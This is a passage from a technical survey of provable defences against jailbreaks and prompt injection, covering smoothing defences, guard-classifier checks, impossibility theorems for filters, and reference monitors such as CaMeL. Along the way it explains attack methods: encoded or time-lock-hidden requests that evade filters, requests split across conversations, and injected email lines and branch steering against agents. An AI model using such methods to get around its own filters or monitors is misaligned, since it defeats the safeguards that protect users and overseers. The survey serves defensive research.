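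Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, both with 7 billion parameters. Attack success fell quickly with the first few changes and then levelled off above zero. For GCG against Llama 2, the curve that best fitted the success rate after $k$ random replacements was

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

According to this curve, about 1.3% of attacks succeed however many characters change. Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after at least $k$ changes. Suppose a prompt has $m$ characters, $s$ of them in the attack string, and SmoothLLM makes $r$ random replacements per copy. If $X$ is the number of replacements that land in the attack string, then

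$$\alpha\ge(1-\varepsilon)\Pr[X\ge k],\qquad \Pr[X=i]=\binom si\binom{m-s}{r-i}\Big/\binom mr$$

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character attack string, and SmoothLLM replaces 24 characters. With $\varepsilon=5\%$, the fitted curve requires $k=6$. At least six replacements fall in the attack string 97.8% of the time, so $\alpha$ is at least 92.9%. With ten copies, the formula gives a failure rate of at most about one in 48,000. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero, as in the original assumption, would lower that bound to one in 44 million.

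Even the more cautious figure is probably too optimistic. The theorem requires an $\varepsilon$ that holds for the particular attack string, but the fitted curve averages over many strings. If the remaining 1.3% comes from a few strings that still work after almost any change, all ten copies of those prompts will tend to fail together, and the vote will fail for about one attack in 77. A developer could check this by testing each string many times and looking at the worst ones.

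The curve also must be refitted for each model and attack. PAIR, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, lost effectiveness more slowly than GCG and levelled off at a higher success rate, probably because a few misspellings rarely change what a persuasive paragraph means.

### How the two defences perform

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DR-Smoothing and compares it with both defences. DR-Smoothing damages each copy of the prompt as SmoothLLM does, then rewrites it as normal text before the model answers. The table shows attack success on Vicuna, an old and poorly protected model. AutoDAN-Turbo, like PAIR, writes its attacks in ordinary language. The last column is the share of harmless instructions that the system followed correctly.

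| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| DR-Smoothing | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

Erase-and-check did best against the attacks, but both older defences halved the model's usefulness. If erase-and-check passed unblocked prompts to the model unchanged, it must have blocked about half of the instructions that Vicuna would otherwise have followed. Kumar and colleagues reported that it blocked only 2% to 3% of harmless prompts, perhaps because theirs were short, simple questions. A filter that blocks so much will also stop many attacks that its certificate doesn't cover, so PAIR's 6% success rate is weak evidence that the filter detects such attacks.

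The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about any defence that votes over altered copies. To fail with probability at most $\delta$, it is enough that

$$\alpha\ge\frac12+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac1\delta}$$

For ten copies and a 5% failure rate, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be at least 89%. It doesn't establish that $\alpha$ is this high for any particular attack. Its bound is also looser than the binomial formula, which requires only about 70% in the same case.

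### Checking a region inside a guard classifier

Both of these certificates treat the filter or model as a black box and consider changes to the text. Kezins and colleagues examine the guard classifier's internal numbers instead. By its last layer, a classifier has turned the prompt into a point $z$ with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

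$$f(z)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_iz_i\Big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac1{1+e^{-u}}$$

The researchers took 10,000 toxic texts, found the point for each, and drew a box around the points, turning its sides to fit them closely. The box allows each coordinate to vary between a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $u_i$. Since $\sigma$ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box comes from the lowest total. Each coordinate can vary separately, so the lowest total takes the worse end of every range:

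$$\min_{z\in\text{box}}f(z)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\,w_iu_i)\Big)$$

For example, let the weights be 2 and −1, with $b=0$. If the first coordinate ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is $2\times1-1\times1=1$, and the lowest score is 0.73. The classifier therefore flags every point in the box if the alarm threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.8. The calculation is exact and takes almost no time, even though the box contains infinitely many points.

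The three classifiers that failed this check were based on GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT. The researchers tested each one with a single large box and with a set of smaller ones, at two alarm thresholds. In every case, the boxes contained a point that the classifier would score as harmless.

They also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped probability distributions fitted to the same points, and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would flag. The table gives this coverage alongside the number of harmless texts that each classifier wrongly flagged in a test of 100. The standard threshold balances missed toxic texts against false alarms, while the cautious one is low enough to catch all 100 toxic texts in the same test.

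| Classifier | Coverage, standard threshold | Harmless texts flagged | Coverage, cautious threshold | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 25 | 98% | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 3 | 80% | 3 |
| BERT | 55% | 6 | 100% | 59 |

The BERT classifier has perfect coverage but blocks most harmless texts. The coverage percentages describe the fitted clouds, which may not match real prompts well. In testing, the Llama classifier caught all 100 toxic texts despite its 80% coverage, while GPT-2's caught 85 at the threshold that gave it 90% coverage. For Llama, the researchers had to use a cloud that ignores how the coordinates vary together, which may explain part of the gap between its coverage and its test result.

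### Whether a failing point matters

A failing point inside a box is a problem for users only if some harmful prompt leads to it. The worst corner of a box combines the worst value of every coordinate, and those values may come from hundreds of different texts, so quite possibly no prompt could produce them all at once. Some boxes also contained many harmless texts, which the classifier is supposed to pass, so a failing point there could represent a harmless request.

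Kezins and colleagues have a better argument that the gaps are real. Some of the 10,000 toxic texts they used to build the regions scored far below the standard thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.002 for GPT-2 (threshold 0.37), 0.003 for Llama (0.80) and 0.070 for BERT (0.48). These are failures on actual text, including plainly sexist and racist remarks.

However, this evidence also makes the proof less useful. A box that encloses all 10,000 points must include the ones with these low scores, so it was bound to fail. Running the classifier on the same texts would alone have revealed the problem. The check would add more if a box passed, because it would prove something about points that nobody had tested.

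Even if a box passed, the proof would cover only the last layer, so it wouldn't guarantee that a new harmful prompt would land inside the box. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the harmful texts held back for testing. A complete certificate would require tracing every possible wording through all the earlier layers, and existing methods for this become too slow or too imprecise on large language models. The study covered only toxic language and didn't test commercial systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

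### Requests reworded with the same meaning

None of these certificates guarantees protection against an attacker who rewords the request. Erase-and-check works only if the original harmful request remains intact, so that deleting the additions exposes it, and the story version of the gas question may not contain that request. SmoothLLM works only against attacks that fail when a few characters are changed at random, and a story still works with typing errors. The boxes cover a reworded request only if it falls inside one.

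In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested erase-and-check and SmoothLLM on six open-weight models, using fluent jailbreaks mostly from public sources. Neither defence changed the average attack success rate much. The theorems behind both defences remain correct, but their conditions don't hold for these prompts.

A certificate that covers rewording would need a precise definition of which prompts have the same meaning. Certificates for image classifiers can use the size of the pixel change instead, because small changes to pixels rarely change what a picture shows. Researchers can add random noise to an image and prove that its classification stays the same under any change below a certain size. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that such noise has no direct equivalent for words, and proposes random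 deletion instead. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a request, and the story version requests the same instructions as the plain question with few of the same words.

Some defences try to handle meaning directly. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces SmoothLLM's random character changes with paraphrases and summaries, then takes a vote. In the comparison by Lin and colleagues, its best version reduced PAIR's success rate on Vicuna to 22%, against 52% for SmoothLLM, and preserved most of the model's usefulness. However, the method has no certificate, and a faithful paraphrase of a harmful story may be as effective as the original.

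*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trains guard models to give consistent scores to different wordings of the same answer. A language model writes the paraphrases, and another checks that the meaning hasn't changed. This training can improve the filter that erase-and-check relies on. If the filter learns to recognise a particular rewording of the gas question, the certificate then covers that rewording with up to 20 extra tokens at the end. But the developer can only test a sample of rewordings, and an attacker can look for one that the filter misses.

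## Theorems on what filters cannot do, and rules that can be enforced exactly

Several theorems show that, under certain assumptions, even a better filter cannot close every gap. These theorems differ greatly in which models and filters they cover, and they do not rule out exact guarantees about some of the actions an assistant takes.

### Bringing out rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study models that have no separate filter. They score sentences from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good behaviour, and treat the model's probabilities as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

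$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ of the badly behaved part can be tiny, but a prompt $s$ changes it. The odds in favour of that part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

A prompt therefore raises the odds if the badly behaved part would be more likely to write it. Wolf and colleagues assume that, for text typical of that part, the logarithm of the second fraction grows by at least $\beta$ per sentence on average. They prove that a prompt of

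$$\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log4\Big)$$

sentences can then bring the model's average score to within $\varepsilon$ of the limit that defines the bad part's behaviour.

Suppose the bad part has a weight $\alpha$ of one in 500 million, $\beta$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are in the range that the researchers estimated for Llama models. The formula then gives a length of 2.4 sentences. Training that made the bad part a million times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences. Extra computation helps even less. Best-of-N with a perfect scorer adds a $\log N$ term to the formula, so 1,000 answers add 0.7 sentences.

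In an experiment on agreeableness, a mild trait, Llama 2-13B's behaviour changed after about three sentences. A standard safety instruction delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem's assumptions are demanding. Any model can be divided on paper into a good part and a bad part, but the theorem also requires the bad part to behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and to remain distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. It also describes the worst case, in which people use the most effective prompts rather than the ones they usually send.

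Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could help, but a limit of two or three sentences would make most assistants useless. Letting the system abstain is a better solution. Best-of-N returns an answer even when all $N$ are bad, but if the same perfect scorer could also return nothing, the system would never give a bad answer to any prompt. The theorem therefore limits what training, safety instructions and selection can achieve, but not what a separate filter can.

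### Screening for meaning

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider filters that judge what a text means. Some answers contain computer programs, and Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can correctly decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter that blocks every program it can't verify. Such a filter would never pass a harmful program, but it would block many harmless ones.

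Their other proof covers answers of limited length. Suppose a filter sees only the answer, and permits some texts and forbids others. The user could give the model a code that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one, then decode the answer privately. For any two texts, some code turns one into the other, so a filter that must forbid everything a user could decode into something harmful has to forbid every text.

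This holds for any model that can follow arbitrary coding instructions, and for any filter that sees only answers, however powerful. But the result counts every conceivable code as a threat. If "Good morning" stood for a set of instructions for making poisonous gas, the code itself would have to contain those instructions, so its user would learn nothing from the answer. More general codes are a problem, but the user has to explain them to the model, and a filter that reads the whole conversation can look for the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover such filters. Anthropic's newer classifiers, which judge each answer together with the conversation, are an example.

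### Harm from harmless pieces

Checking the whole conversation doesn't help if the user spreads a request over several conversations, because a filter can't determine from one of them what the user will build from all the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues point out that each function in a malicious program may be harmless by itself. They find the same idea in Isaac Asimov's fiction, where several robots together poison a person through actions that each seem innocent.

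An assistant with only two permitted answers could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, if it followed instructions reliably enough. At eight bits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 answers, or 160 days at a limit of 100 answers a day. Such limits are therefore a good defense in this extreme case, but they help much less when six ordinary answers are enough or when the attacker has many accounts.

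The user also has to know how the pieces fit together. Someone who asks for the letters of the alphabet one by one can assemble the gas instructions only if they already know them. The danger is greatest with users who know enough to ask the right questions but not enough to manage without the answers. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem, controlling who has access and monitoring what users do over time.

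### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, examine filters that screen prompts. They assume that the filter runs much faster than the model and can't see the model's weights or internal workings. Their impossibility proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from 1996. Anyone can make such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a long series of steps that more computers can't speed up. Cryptographers commonly assume that such puzzles exist, but this hasn't been proved.

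The attacker in the proof locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't, then hides the puzzle in the seemingly random word choices of an ordinary prompt. A filter as fast as the proof assumes can't distinguish these prompts from harmless ones, so it can stop them only by blocking harmless prompts about as often.

The theorem shows that at least one such model exists for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts. Ball and colleagues construct this model and give it a mode for finding and opening the puzzles. The proof doesn't show that any existing assistant has such a mode. In a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), they reply that an outside body may have to filter models it can't inspect. Its filter would have to work for all of them, so one counterexample is enough to rule it out. This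 is a strong argument against relying on one universal filter, but a developer only has to protect its own models.

Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as covering any filter-based system, including future ones. The theorem does not go that far, because it leaves open whether a particular assistant can understand hidden requests that its own filter misses, which testing can help answer. Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to Llama Guard 2, a small filter from 2024, which let 34% through. When they disguised the same prompts with simple encodings, it let through 66% to 88%, depending on the encoding. These figures measure only the filter, and an attack also needs a model that can decode the prompt and will answer it.

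One reply is to use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues object that somebody would then have to make the filter itself safe, and that a developer with a safe model of equal ability could use that model instead. The second point is less convincing if the filter is good at judging requests but poor at answering them. A more practical objection is that an equally large filter could roughly double the computation per request. Running it only on prompts that a smaller filter flags wouldn't get around the theorem, because the smaller filter wouldn't flag the harmful prompts that the theorem concerns.

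A developer can also give the filter access to the model's internals, a case the theorem doesn't cover. For example, the first stage of Anthropic's newer classifiers uses little compute but reads the main model's activations. Another option is to limit how long the model can reason, which keeps it from doing work that the filter can't check. Inference scaling, which lets a model reason for longer, may help it apply its rules, but it also widens the gap in computing power between the model and a fixed filter. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) links many jailbreaks to this gap.

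A filter on the answers could still catch plain instructions for making the gas. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for answer filters, even for filters more powerful than the model, but it requires a form of harm that neither the model nor the filter can calculate. If they could calculate it, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) observes, the calculation would itself be a filter. The result is more relevant to something like a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, where the harm might appear only after somebody carries out the plan.

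### Rules about actions

All these results concern filters that have to recognise harm in text. Many rules about an assistant's actions are much simpler to check. For example, a program can check exactly whether a payment goes to an approved account without understanding why the assistant is making it.

A program that does this is called a reference monitor. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes how it handles each tool call:

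1. The monitor stops the call before it runs.
2. It works out what state the call would lead to, such as a new account balance.
3. If that state breaks a rule, it blocks the call and tells the assistant why. Otherwise it lets the call run and records the new state.

For rules of this kind, the system can meet the strongest form of guarantee, which is that the probability of a forbidden action is zero for every prompt. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves such a guarantee without assuming anything about how the language model behaves. If a jailbreak makes the model request a forbidden action, the monitor still blocks it. The proof does assume that every relevant action passes through the monitor and that the monitor correctly identifies what each action does.

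*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) works out exactly which rules a monitor of this type can enforce. Any violation of the rule must happen at a definite step, and the monitor must be able to recognise it from the record of past actions and the checks available to it. "Never pay an account that isn't on the list" meets both conditions. "Close every support ticket eventually" fails the first, because the assistant could always close the ticket later. "Never help anyone make poisonous gas" fails the second unless somebody can translate it into specific actions to forbid.

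### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), applies this approach to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send some meeting notes to Bob, whose address is in an email. Someone has added a line to that email telling the assistant to send the notes to a different address. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how CaMeL handles such a request:

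1. A planning model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the email or the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, gets Bob's address from the email and sends the notes to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the contents of the email and the notes as data, and the planning model never sees them.
3. A second language model, which can't use any tools, extracts the address from the email.
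4. The interpreter attaches tags to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from that data inherits the tags.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy written in ordinary code. The policy looks at the tool, the data and the tags, and allows or blocks the call.

The hidden line can't add a step, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing that line. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The system can only follow a plan based on the user's request and other trusted information.

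Even with a fixed plan, the hidden line could cause the second model to extract the attacker's address, and the plan would then send the notes there. CaMeL therefore also needs tags and policies. If the tags show that the owner of that address may not read the notes, the policy blocks the email.

### Test results and lost tasks

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 tasks that involve email, banking, travel and workplace chat. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarises CaMeL's original results. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no attack of the kind it covers succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

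The seven-point loss is probably an underestimate. Li, Wen and colleagues (*AgentDyn*, 2026) point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the assistant to change its plan after seeing new information. They built 60 tasks that all require this, such as purchases where a website requires the user to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these than an undefended assistant did, because its fixed plan blocks useful instructions as well as an attacker's.

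Assistants that operate a computer through its screen have even more situations to anticipate. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write long programs with a branch for each situation the assistant might encounter. Their system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without this restriction.

The guarantee can also fail when several assistants work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave one assistant access to a database and another access to messaging, and had a third coordinate them. Each ran CaMeL. The coordinator treated text from the database as untrusted but included it in its request to the messaging assistant, which treated the whole request as trusted. Instructions hidden in the database could therefore change the messaging assistant's plan. The researchers prove that nearly any such group of assistants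 has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The table shows how often attacks succeeded in 949 tests per model and setting, on a version of AgentDojo for groups of assistants.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each assistant | Multi-CaMeL |
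|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two strongest models resisted nearly all these attacks without CaMeL, so the test shows little benefit from adding it to them. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make GPT-5.5 immune, since in a large trial, attackers who adapted succeeded against every leading model. CaMeL's advantage is that its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the testers tried.

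CaMeL also reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a separate set of 112 industrial tasks, running CaMeL in each assistant reduced the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share those two models completed by less than one further point.

### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't stop someone from asking how to make the gas. It also controls only actions, not text, so a hidden instruction can still make the second model write a misleading summary, and the user may well act on it. The labels can also be wrong from the start if somebody persuades the user to paste untrusted text into the request.

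An attacker can also influence which part of the plan the assistant follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. For example, if the plan includes closing any cookie notice, an advertisement that looks like one may trick the assistant into clicking it. The assistant is still following its plan, and a policy can't easily prevent this because a click means different things on different screens. They tested extra checks on what the assistant sees, but these only make such attacks harder.

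Information can also leak indirectly. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks, one of which exploits errors that an attacker can trigger while the program is running. Some tasks also require untrusted text to determine an action, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if an email asks for one. CaMeL can ask the user to approve these actions, but people who see many requests may start approving them without reading them.

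### Who writes the rules

The monitor enforces only the rules it has, so a missing or badly written rule leaves a gap. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for CaMeL and similar systems, whose guarantees depend on a specification that somebody has to supply.

Having a language model write the rules saves work but weakens the guarantee. Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions, can let a model update those permissions during a task. Narisetty and colleagues tested it with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 45% to 27%. An attack designed to fool the model that writes the permissions succeeded only 2.6% of the time, though the researchers acknowledge that this attack may have been weak. They contrast the result with twelve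 defences that train the model or detect suspicious text, most of which adaptive attackers broke more than 90% of the time.

Other systems from 2026 help people check the rules. *Tether* (2026) lets the operator state what must never happen, such as secret data reaching the assistant, and looks for a proof that the written policy prevents it over any sequence of actions:

$$\forall \bar a:\ \neg\,\psi_{\text{bad}}\big(\text{exec}(S_0,\bar a)\big)$$

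Starting from state $S_0$, no sequence of actions $\bar a$ leads to the bad outcome $\psi_{\text{bad}}$ while the policy is in force. A language model helps write the proof, and the proof checker Lean verifies it, so a faulty proof can't pass because of the model's mistakes. This is useful because realistic policies are long. The policy in *Tether*'s experiments has 24 rules, plus many lists of exceptions.

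*CaMeLoT* checks CaMeL's plan before the plan runs, so it can enforce some rules that a step-by-step monitor can't, such as a rule that every ticket must be closed by the end of the task. If the plan breaks a rule, the system shows the planning model a sequence of steps that leads to the violation and prompts it for a new plan. The system simplifies loops to keep the check manageable, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

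Checked rules can also guard against some harms that come from combining harmless pieces. Suppose an assistant can order household chemicals, and two common products produce a toxic gas when mixed. A monitor that checks each order separately would allow both, but one that keeps a record of orders can enforce a rule against ordering both in the same month, whatever reason the user gives. The rule would inconvenience people who want both products for cleaning, and it wouldn't stop anyone from buying the second one at a shop.
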